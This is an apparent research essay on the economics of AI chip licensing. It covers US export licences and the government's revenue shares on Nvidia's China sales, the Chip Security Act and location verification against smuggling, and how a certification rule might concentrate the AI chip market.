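If performance per chip rises 1.6-fold a year, a new chip does about 2.5 times the work of a two-year-old one and four times the work of a three-year-old one. A $1,000 fee would therefore make little difference to owners of two-year-old chips but would lead owners to retire most three-year-old ones.

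Chip designers already pay a fee of this kind for software. Vendors such as Cadence and Synopsys usually charge a yearly fee for each processor core (one of the processing units in an ordinary processor), however fast it is. *How Does EDA Licensing Structure Affect Carbon Emissions?* (Sivakumar and Gerstlauer, 2026) models how this affects hardware purchases. It finds that replacing every core every year is cheaper when the yearly licence costs more than 1/(*f* − 1) times as much as the core, where *f* is the factor by which speed improves each year. The threshold is about 12 for Intel's cores, which became about 8 per cent faster with each generation, and about 6.5 for AMD's, which became about 15 per cent faster. The paper estimates the actual ratio at 100, with a licence of about $10,000 a year on a core worth about $100.

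In the model, a customer with a fixed amount of work buys 1,304 cores over 50 years under the yearly licence, but would buy only 234 if the software vendor charged by the amount of work. The yearly fee thus increases hardware sales 5.6-fold, although the software vendor sells no hardware. The model's prices come from industry forums and conversations because vendors don't publish them. The model also assumes a new generation every year, while the real interval is one and a half to two years. At two years, the thresholds would be about 25 for Intel and 13 for AMD, still far below 100.

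The case for yearly replacement is much weaker for AI chips because they are expensive. With a 1.6-fold improvement each year, the same formula gives a threshold of 1.7, which means the yearly fee would have to be 1.7 times the chip's price, or about $72,000 for a $43,000 chip. No proposed fee is close to that. A realistic fee could only shorten the life of chips already near the end of it, as in the example with four times the work.

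Both calculations assume that the owner has a fixed amount of work to do. In a shortage, an owner can keep the old chips, buy new ones and rent out all of them. An H100 that earns $11,800 a year after running costs is worth keeping until the fee approaches that amount. A fee of $333 or even $3,000 in late 2026 would therefore probably have led owners to scrap very few H100s, and only where they needed the space or electricity for new chips.

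A fee set as a percentage of a model provider's revenue, or charged per unit of computing, is the same whether the work runs on old chips or new ones, so it gives nobody a reason to replace chips. Petrie's licence permits a certain number of clock cycles. If someone charged for those cycles, the fee would encourage replacement much as a yearly fee per chip would, because new chips do more work in each cycle.

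An annual fee of $1,000 on each of the roughly 9.2 million AI chips that Nvidia sold from 2022 to September 2025 would bring in about $9 billion a year, around 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the October 2026 rate. If the fee led an owner to replace four old chips with a new one, the fee income from that owner would fall from $4,000 a year to $1,000. Nvidia would still gain, because it would make a gross profit of about $37,500 on the new chip. This assumes that $10,000 of the chip's yearly cost is its purchase price spread over five years, which implies a price of $50,000. A regulator that kept the fee would lose $3,000 a year and make no profit on the new chip.

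Nvidia would lose part of the gain because buyers would pay less for new chips, as they would with a commission. A buyer who expects to pay $1,000 a year for five years will pay up to $5,000 less for the chip. A fee on older chips alone would avoid this, at least until buyers expected new chips to become subject to it. A regulator might justify such a fee if chips without a built-in licence check needed more frequent inspections.

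## US export licences, the regime chip makers already face

The United States already licenses AI chips, but only for export. Since 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the most advanced chips to China, and the government has changed the list of restricted chips several times. The chips do not check for licences themselves, but the government decides which sales can go ahead, and since 2025 it has sought a percentage of the proceeds. The regime therefore gives some evidence of who collects a commission when a government controls the approvals.

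### The government asks for a share

Nvidia designed the H20 as a slower chip it could sell in China without a licence. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it would need one. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter to 27 April, about 12 per cent of data-centre revenue. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy.

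In August, President Trump reportedly agreed with Nvidia and AMD that each would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from AI chip sales to China. In December he approved sales of the H200, a much faster chip, for a 25 per cent share, according to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*. The December offer also covered AMD's MI325X, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Both rates fall within the 15–30 per cent proposed in the 2025 forum plan, but under that plan Nvidia would collect the money rather than pay it.

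The 15 per cent deal was legally questionable. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging fees for handling licence applications. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, but this is a weak defence if a company can't get a licence without agreeing.

The government collects the 25 per cent share differently, as an import tariff. Under the licensing rule of January 2026, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they enter the United States as imports and are subject to the tariff. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) bases the tariff on a 1962 trade law that covers imports threatening national security, and exempts chips that help to build up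 the American technology industry. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as covering chips that are not intended for use in the United States. In practice, then, it is a charge on exports that the government collects when the chips are imported. A court might agree, but only if somebody sued, and Nvidia seems unlikely to, having lobbied for months to be allowed to make these sales.

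The ban on export taxes would not apply to a fee on chips used inside the United States. But the fee would probably need a vote in Congress, which would then decide who received the money.

### What the licences brought in

| Period | Rule | Government's share | Nvidia's sales of these chips to China | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to April 2025 | H20 needs a licence from 9 April | None | $4.6bn | 12% |
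| From August 2025 | Some H20 licences | 15% | About $60m | Under 1% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | H200 licences | 25% | Under $0.9bn | Under 1% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | H200 licences | 25% | $2.4bn | 2.2% |
| Quarter to January 2027 | H200 licences | 25% | None forecast | – |

American licences were not the main obstacle to chip sales in China in 2026. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) cites House committee figures showing that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal" so far. In its August filing, Nvidia attributed this to Chinese government restrictions on the sales.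 The company had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed and had taken a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s.

Sales picked up in the October quarter and then stopped. Colette Kress told investors on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that she gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts would buy only about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, so Nvidia had probably not counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales.

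Based on Nvidia's figures, the government collected at most about $820 million in 2026. That is $600 million from a quarter of the $2.4 billion, plus up to about $220 million from a quarter of the July quarter's sales. The true total is probably lower, because the $2.4 billion covers every licensed chip of the H200's generation and customs may value a chip below its final price. If Chinese companies had bought all 900,000 approved chips at $25,000, the government's share would have been about $5.6 billion. The 15 per cent share would have been only $9 million on $60 million of H20 sales.

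The licence requirement cost Nvidia far more than the commission did. Had H20 sales stayed at $4.6 billion a quarter, Nvidia would have earned about $27.6 billion from them in the six quarters to October 2026. It got $3.4 billion or less from licensed chips. The shortfall of at least $24 billion is less than 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one recent quarter. Nvidia could offset some of the shortfall by using the same factory capacity for other customers, and Beijing's restrictions caused part of it.

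### Who paid the 25 per cent

Nvidia says it could not pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers and does not expect to if it sells there again. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, Nvidia normally keeps $75. After a $25 tariff it keeps $50, so the government gets a third of the gross profit. On $2.4 billion of H200 sales, gross profit would fall from $1.8 billion to $1.2 billion. To earn the same $75 as on a sale elsewhere, Nvidia would have to charge a Chinese buyer $133. Because Nvidia had already sold every newer chip, selling to China made sense mainly for older chips that other customers wanted less, or as a way to keep a position there.

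Pass-through was probably zero because Chinese buyers had other suppliers. Fortune (2025) reported that Huawei and other Chinese chip makers were catching up, and that Chinese officials were urging companies to stop buying from Nvidia. A seller whose customers can switch has to absorb a fee that its competitors don't pay. A provider paying a commission on Nvidia's chips would likewise have to absorb it when competing with a provider on TPUs. The Chinese case is extreme, though, because the government was pushing customers away, so American customers would probably end up paying a larger share of a fee.

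### Nvidia's influence on the conditions

The January 2026 rule replaced a general presumption against these sales with case-by-case review. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, Chinese buyers had to accept screening, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. If the shipment limit applies to each chip model separately, the limit for older models will shrink as American customers move to newer ones.

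Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a congressional committee in December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shown the company a proposed version of these conditions early in the year. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for comments, and Teter relayed the Chinese companies' position on a call with US government agencies. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), which summarises the committee's account, says it is unclear whether the department adopted any of their changes. The department replied that agencies have long discussed licence conditions with applicants, and that the final terms protected national security.

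Nvidia seems to have had more influence on the decision to allow the sales at all. According to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*, the secretaries of state and the treasury thought the president had agreed to tighter controls on chips. After Jensen Huang telephoned him to recommend the H200 sales, the policy changed, and months of planning went to waste. This account comes from unnamed officials who lost the argument, but it suggests that a chip maker can shape a licensing regime without granting the licences itself. Nvidia's influence had limits, as it sought permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips in China and did not get it.

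### Tracking chips after they leave

An export licence relies on the buyer's promises, which smugglers break after the sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a shell company in a third country typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months.

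The response in Congress is the Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 9 May 2025. A bipartisan House group followed on 15 May (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The bill would have the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported AI chips are. Chip makers would also have to report credible signs that chips had reached a banned user. According to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, it leaves the method open and lets companies choose regular inspections, which suits data centres that stay off the internet.

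The cheapest way to check a chip's location is probably a timed signal. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached that conclusion in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signal takes *t* milliseconds to go there and back, the chip is within 100 × *t* kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there over fibre would take at least 25 milliseconds.

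An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. To make a smuggled chip look nearby, a smuggler would need to extract its secret key or leave a genuine chip behind to answer in its place. The method is also too coarse near a border. For example, a server in Hong Kong could not tell whether a chip was there or in neighbouring Shenzhen. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the bill did not specify what would happen if owners faked their signals.

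Also, a chip that fails a location check keeps working while the maker reports it and the government investigates. An off-switch or an expiring licence would stop the chip without anyone having to find it. This matters for the makers' income because the owner of a chip that never stops working doesn't have to pay a commission or buy a replacement.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a co-sponsor of the Act, originally wanted both. Lilly's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* reports that the plans he described in May 2025 included a lock that would keep smuggled chips from starting up. The draft that CSIS examined put off stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until the government had studied whether they were feasible. Infobae reports that Foster now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and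 make each chip verify that licence before connecting. This comes closer to a hardware licensing regime than anything else in Congress, and Foster's party will control Congress from January.

| Rule or tool | What it requires | If a chip ends up in the wrong place | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Permission before shipping | Prosecution; the chip keeps working | In force |
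| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Software that reports a chip's identity and location | No announced penalty; the chip keeps working | Nvidia plans to require it of neoclouds outside the US |
| Chip Security Act | Tracking or stock checks for exported chips | The maker must report it; the chip keeps working | In the defence bill, not yet law |
| Foster's planned bill | A licence that the chip checks before connecting | The chip would not connect | To be introduced in 2027 |

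### The bill's progress to December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that by November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on China. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

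On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent the leaders needed, agreed to keep all three bills in the final text. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that the bills had changed little and that Congress expected to release the whole package within days. By then the Chip Security Act offered a choice between a mechanism that tracks location and one that monitors a company's inventory. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century. According to Mint, the White House has signalled that it will support some of the measures, including chip tracking.

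Even if the bill becomes law this month, the requirement would come only after the Commerce Department had written the regulations. It would bring Nvidia no replacement sales, because inspections and software both work with chips that customers already own.

### Renting chips from abroad

Export licences originally covered shipments, so a Chinese company could remotely use chips it couldn't buy by renting them from a data centre in a third country such as Malaysia. BIS moved to close that gap in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, explains that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

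The rule affects Nvidia's own plans. Firmus, its revenue-sharing partner in Indonesia, is building a campus for up to 170,000 GPUs, which would be worth about $7.3 billion at the 2025 B300 price of $43,000. Any that have yet to ship would now need the government's approval as well as Nvidia's. Like Nvidia's attempt to approve its partners' customers, the rule depends on who is renting the chip, regardless of which AI model it runs.

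The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10–14 per cent of annual revenue at the October quarter's rate. Kress said the rule would not affect revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips. Both can be right if Jefferies counted the sales that the rule could block and Kress meant the loss after Nvidia sold those chips to other customers. A chip shortage protects Nvidia when it loses a market, just as it limits what Nvidia gains from replacement sales. If demand weakened, the loss could come closer to Jefferies' estimate.

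### Nvidia's objections and its concession

For most of this period, Nvidia said publicly that smuggling was a minor problem. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anybody had diverted AI chips. That August the company published its statement against kill switches. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable.

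Nvidia seems to have been more relaxed in private. Foster says that when he asked its representatives about the bill's measures against smuggling, they said the company could of course comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. However, the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence and confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in.

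Nvidia fought harder against another bill, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips before any went to China but added nothing to the chips themselves. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed from the 2025 defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored it, told Huang at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. Banks is hardly neutral, but even if his figure is right, it equals only about eight minutes of Nvidia's gross profit. So the campaign proves little about how much Nvidia expected to lose, but it does suggest that the company was more concerned about who could buy its chips than about what they contained.

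On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which is free, so that BIS could check the identity and location of their chips. The company also promised physical inspections after delivery, backed the new remote-access rules and asked Congress to give them a firm basis in law. Two weeks earlier, The Korea Times had cited a report that Nvidia was one of the strongest opponents in Washington of curbs on remote access. Nvidia also endorsed "first and best access" to leading American chips for customers in the United States and allied countries, which is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required.

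The concession is narrow. The 100,000 GPUs that the tool covered in November are about 1 per cent of the 9.2 million AI chips that Nvidia sold between 2022 and September 2025. But most of those 9.2 million chips are in American data centres or with hyperscalers, which the requirement leaves out. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for neoclouds that don't comply. The announcement includes no commitment to an off-switch, so the 2025 statement still stands.

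### Cost, lost buyers or politics

Cost explains little of the earlier resistance. Chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, and adding location is a modest change. Google already tracks its own AI chips for security, two people with direct knowledge told Reuters. The Standard lists new compliance costs among the bill's effects, and the duty to report suspected diversion could cost Nvidia some sales, since a maker that tracks its chips can't easily claim ignorance of where they went. But the $1 billion of smuggled chips is about 2 per cent of what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in one quarter of mid-2025. Customers were queuing, so Nvidia would have sold most of those chips to someone else.

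The evidence better supports the fear of losing buyers. In August 2025 Chinese officials questioned whether Nvidia's chips were a security risk, after people in Washington had discussed putting back doors and kill switches in them. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. So discussion of a control gave Beijing an argument for keeping the chips out before any law required one, though the argument may have been a convenient one, because China wants its companies to buy domestic chips anyway. Beijing also held back the H200 in 2026, when the licences involved screening and testing but no tracking device. If Nvidia had accepted tracking in 2025, it might have lost Chinese sales that it was going to lose regardless.

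This would also explain why Nvidia gave way so easily in late November 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, so by the end of the month it had few Chinese customers left who might be scared away.

But political pressure rose sharply at the same time. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia's chips. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, and Megaspeed said it complied with export law. Huang was back as chief executive by the end of the month and due to face three congressional committees in the first week of December. Nvidia made its announcement at the start of that week, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

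The dates are too close together to fully separate the two explanations. Politics probably explains the timing better, since the tool had existed for nearly a year and the same announcement created a chief compliance officer and a new national security team, which have little to do with Chinese buyers' fears. The concession cost Nvidia little because it had lost the Chinese market. Nvidia gives the tool away, and neither explanation suggests that it saw tracking as a source of income.

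### Wider market access as payment for controls

Some supporters of chip controls argue that makers could profit from them by regaining export sales, even without a commission or replacement sales. Petrie made this case in 2024 as part of his design for offline licensing, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also argues that wider market access could reward makers for adding controls. Governments block some exports because they can't see or stop what happens to a chip after the sale. If a government could verify a chip's location, or if the chip stopped working without a valid licence, the risk would fall and the government could approve sales it now refuses. The maker would then earn its usual margin on sales to customers it had lost.

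Whether the control raises a chip maker's profit depends on how many existing buyers it drives away. Suppose a chip costs a quarter of its price to make and the government takes a share *t* of the newly permitted sales. Each dollar of new sales then earns the chip maker 0.75 − *t* dollars, and each dollar of lost sales costs it 0.75 dollars. The control raises profit if new sales are more than 0.75 / (0.75 − *t*) times lost sales.

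| Government's share of new sales | Gross profit per dollar of new sales | New sales needed to offset $1 of lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| 15% | $0.60 | $1.25 |
| 25% | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $3.00 |

China would have been the obvious place to offer on-chip controls in return for export licences, but Nvidia got its licences to sell there without adding anything to the chip. The US government approved the H200 in return for a quarter of the price, laboratory tests, buyer screening and a limit on quantities. A chip maker that can get permission this way has less reason to offer an off-switch. Beijing also controls access, and it kept most of the approved chips out even though they had no such control in them. Its complaints in 2025 suggest that it would have been less willing to admit chips that Washington could track or disable. On this record, adding controls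 would have brought Nvidia few new Chinese sales and might have lost it some.

The argument works better in Southeast Asia, where customers want the chips and their governments aren't trying to keep the chips out. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval. He worried that the new licences would slow down business with honest customers who had already passed background checks. This is one supplier's view, but adopting the tool in return for easier approval is exactly what the argument predicts. Nvidia has already built the tool, and if Jefferies is right about the sales at risk, its gross profit on them would be $33–46 billion a year.

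Fleet Intelligence can help to catch a chip that leaves the data centre, but it doesn't address the main worry behind the new rule, which is remote use. A chip in Malaysia is where it should be whether a Malaysian or a Chinese company is renting it, so the regulator needs to know who the tenants are. That requires identity checks by the cloud company, or possibly a digital licence that BIS renews only after seeing the list of tenants. Coverage of the 30 November announcement mentions no promise of easier licences in return. If Kress is right that other buyers would take every chip, regaining these markets would add little to Nvidia's revenue while the shortage lasts.

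The bargain also needs a regulator willing to offer access, but Congress is moving to restrict it. The defence bill contains both the tracking requirement and the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia would have to track the chips it exports, but tracking would not make it legal to sell Blackwells in China.

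## Which chip makers would gain or lose under a certification rule

The tracking rule in the defence bill covers exports. A hardware licensing regime would go further by requiring someone to certify that each new chip design checks approvals properly before customers could use it. Certification would probably hurt AMD and the start-ups and help Nvidia a little. Google could gain more than Nvidia if the law exempted chips that a company designs for its own use.

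### Shares by capacity, spending and number of chips

Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 per cent of the total for the five main makers, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts. Google shipped 976,000 (22 per cent), AMD 226,000 and Amazon 221,000 (5 per cent each), and Huawei 132,000 (3 per cent). Adding the squares of these percentages gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of about 4,820. Five equal sellers would score 2,000, and a single seller would score 10,000.

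Suppose AMD's certificate came too late for a whole generation of chips and the law kept Huawei out. The HHI would rise to about 5,650 if their customers moved to the other three makers in proportion to each maker's size, to about 5,200 if they all moved to Google, and to about 5,890 if they all moved to Nvidia.

Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. These thresholds have no legal force for a certification rule, but a rise of 830 points is large by their standard.

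Newer figures change this less than one might expect. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Google's shipments through its design partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nvidia's shipments can be roughly estimated from its $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the October quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts computing hardware, as opposed to networking, at 80–85 per cent of such revenue in recent years. At the 2025 price of about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, that implies about 5.2 million H100-equivalents. If the three smaller makers doubled their shipments over the same months, which is a guess, the HHI would be about 4,500, or about 5,350 without AMD and Huawei.

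| Measure | Nvidia | Google | Others | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity shipped, Q4 2025 | 66% | 22% | 13% | 4,820 |
| Capacity shipped, autumn 2026 (rough estimate) | 62% | 24% | 14% | 4,500 |
| Spending on chips, Q3 2025 | 77% | 7% | 16% | 6,100 |
| Capacity for running AI agents, all chips sold by mid-2026 | At least 73% | At least 14% | Up to 13% | At least 5,500 |
| Number of chips, forecast for 2027 | 33% | 31% | 36% | 2,200–2,450 |

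Shares of spending come from the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 61 per cent of capacity and received 77 per cent of spending. Google supplied 20 per cent of capacity for 7 per cent of spending, about the same sum as buyers spent on Huawei's much smaller output. The gap exists partly because Google's chips are cheaper. Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom's AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* gives $10,500–15,000 for a TPU and $40,000–50,000 for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also exists partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays Broadcom, which leaves out any profit Google would make by selling the chip.

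Revenue in 2026 is similarly concentrated. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion from AI chips and networking in a quarter that roughly coincides with Nvidia's, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in* reports that AMD's data-centre revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, and that Amazon says its chip business would bring in over $25 billion a year if it stood alone. On these figures, Nvidia has about three-quarters of the revenue and the HHI is about 6,000.

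Measuring capacity in AI agents favours Nvidia because it counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's work, gives Nvidia's Blackwell chips 73 per cent of capacity by this measure but 50 per cent of peak arithmetic. The 73 per cent figure is somewhat uncertain, because the newest Blackwell reached about half of its calculated speed in a test on one real model.

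*輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, published by 聯合新聞網, reports a forecast from the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES that Nvidia's share of the AI chip market would fall to a third in 2027. DIGITIMES expects sales of 26 million chips, over 8 million of them Google's. Counting chips ignores price, so it understates Nvidia's share of revenue. Even by this count, the market would score above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the level at which US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

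All these figures are rough. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*. Using the old estimate in the data for the fourth quarter of 2025 would lower the HHI by about 290 points, a third of the effect of losing AMD and Huawei.

### How certification could favour the largest maker

As with payment terminals, a maker of AI chips would pay most of the cost of certification once per design, however many chips it sold. If redesign, laboratory tests and lawyers cost $500 million per generation (an invented figure), that would be 0.1 per cent of Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue at the October rate, about 2 per cent of AMD's, and all the revenue of a start-up with $500 million of sales.

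Delay could cost AMD more than the fee. Nvidia releases new chips every year, so a competitor that waits six months for approval loses half the time in which its chip is new. A delay would also free up production capacity at TSMC, which makes the chips of Nvidia, AMD and all the hyperscalers. In a shortage, TSMC's capacity limits how much each company can sell. If Nvidia took over all of AMD's production and sold the same computing capacity at its own prices, it would gain about $3.8 billion a quarter on the late-2025 figures, or 3.6 per cent of its October data-centre revenue. That is an upper limit, because Google and Amazon would bid for the same capacity. Unlike most of the other gains, this one would be easier to collect in a shortage.

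Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A dominant company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its competitors' costs more. It doesn't have to drive them out of business or sell at a loss, as it would in a price war.

A certification rule could raise Nvidia's profits if it added more to competitors' costs than to Nvidia's. In a hypothetical example, Nvidia can make a chip for $10,000 and its competitors can make an equivalent for $20,000. Nvidia sells 10 million at $20,000, the price at which the competitors would enter, and earns $100 billion. Certification then adds $500 to Nvidia's cost per chip and $2,000 to its competitors'. Nvidia can now charge buyers $22,000, which covers the extra $500 and raises its profit per chip from $10,000 to $11,500. If sales fell to 9 million, it would still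 earn $103.5 billion. Its total profit would fall only if sales dropped by more than 13 per cent.

This is the reasoning behind porby's prediction that Nvidia would favour costly rules. The example assumes that competitors' costs set the price, but in late 2026 the chip shortage sets it. If AMD's costs rose by $2,000 while every chip on the market was already sold, AMD would earn less and Nvidia could charge no more than before. Costly rules would also give Nvidia little advantage over Google, which can afford whatever Nvidia can.

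A maker that controlled the standard could gain in other ways. If the law adopted Nvidia's method of proving what a chip is running, other makers would have to license it or copy it, and their engineers would always be working from a product Nvidia had already finished. Some of them already have some of the technology, because licensing needs some of the same parts as confidential computing, such as protected keys and proof of which software is running. In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, a version of its AI chip for confidential work that it developed with AMD and will offer in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips*.

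Control of the check would also help Nvidia enforce the terms that keep AI companies away from its cheaper gaming chips, which some buyers have linked in large numbers for training, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. Nvidia could profit from this even without a commission.

Nvidia would gain least from no longer competing with used chips, although most of those chips are its own. It made about 69 per cent of the capacity sold by September 2024, but only 62 to 66 per cent of recent shipments. If owners replaced their old chips with the mix that buyers now choose, Nvidia would sell 3.1–3.3 million H100-equivalents to replace the 3.45 million it lost. Some owners would stay with Nvidia because their software depends on CUDA, but every owner would have to choose a supplier again, and Nvidia has the most customers to lose.

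### What happened to web vendors after the GDPR

No country has certified AI chips, so evidence on market concentration has to come from another industry. The best-measured case is probably the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. Websites load software from outside companies, called web technology vendors, for tasks such as showing advertisements and counting visitors. Under the GDPR, a website can be liable for what its vendors do with personal data.

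*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) compares the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used when an EU resident visited, before and after the GDPR took effect. A week after it did, vendor use had fallen by 15 per cent. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, so vendor market concentration, measured by an HHI, rose by 17 per cent. The increase came mostly from vendors that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative share.

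A 17 per cent rise from 4,820 would give about 5,640, which is coincidentally almost the same as the case without AMD and Huawei. The mechanism may still apply to chips, because the GDPR certified no vendors and the websites themselves decided that a well-known vendor was safer. A cloud company liable for unapproved computing might likewise buy the chip that inspectors know best.

On the web, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although the change persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. I expect a similar shift among chip makers to fade more slowly, if at all, because a website can add a vendor with a line of code, while a cloud company that has fitted out a building for one maker's chips will take years to change.

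Other researchers found much the same. Christian Peukert and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), followed more than 110,000 websites and found that every vendor lost business after GDPR, but Google lost relatively less. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of the apps left after GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. A certification rule could do much of its damage by keeping small companies from starting, which an HHI doesn't measure.

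### Buyers that design their own chips

Nvidia's strongest competition comes from the hyperscalers' in-house chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* reports that every hyperscaler now designs its own. Google has also begun selling TPUs outside its cloud, to customers including Apple, Meta and Oracle. The Straits Times cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that these sales will grow from $12 billion in 2026 to over $135 billion by 2028.

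Nvidia's largest end users are also ordering from other chip makers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) measures contracts by the electrical power of the equipment. By July 2026, OpenAI had signed for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 16 gigawatts from AMD and Broadcom. Anthropic had signed for one gigawatt of Nvidia systems and five gigawatts of others. Most of this equipment is not yet running. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments are for TPUs, which would be roughly half of its total.

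The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects OpenAI to seek 12 million TPUs and Anthropic 14 million across 2028 and 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. He also expects Google to ship 30–33 million in those two years. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably not get all they ask for, because that would take about four-fifths of the output or more and leave little for Google itself.

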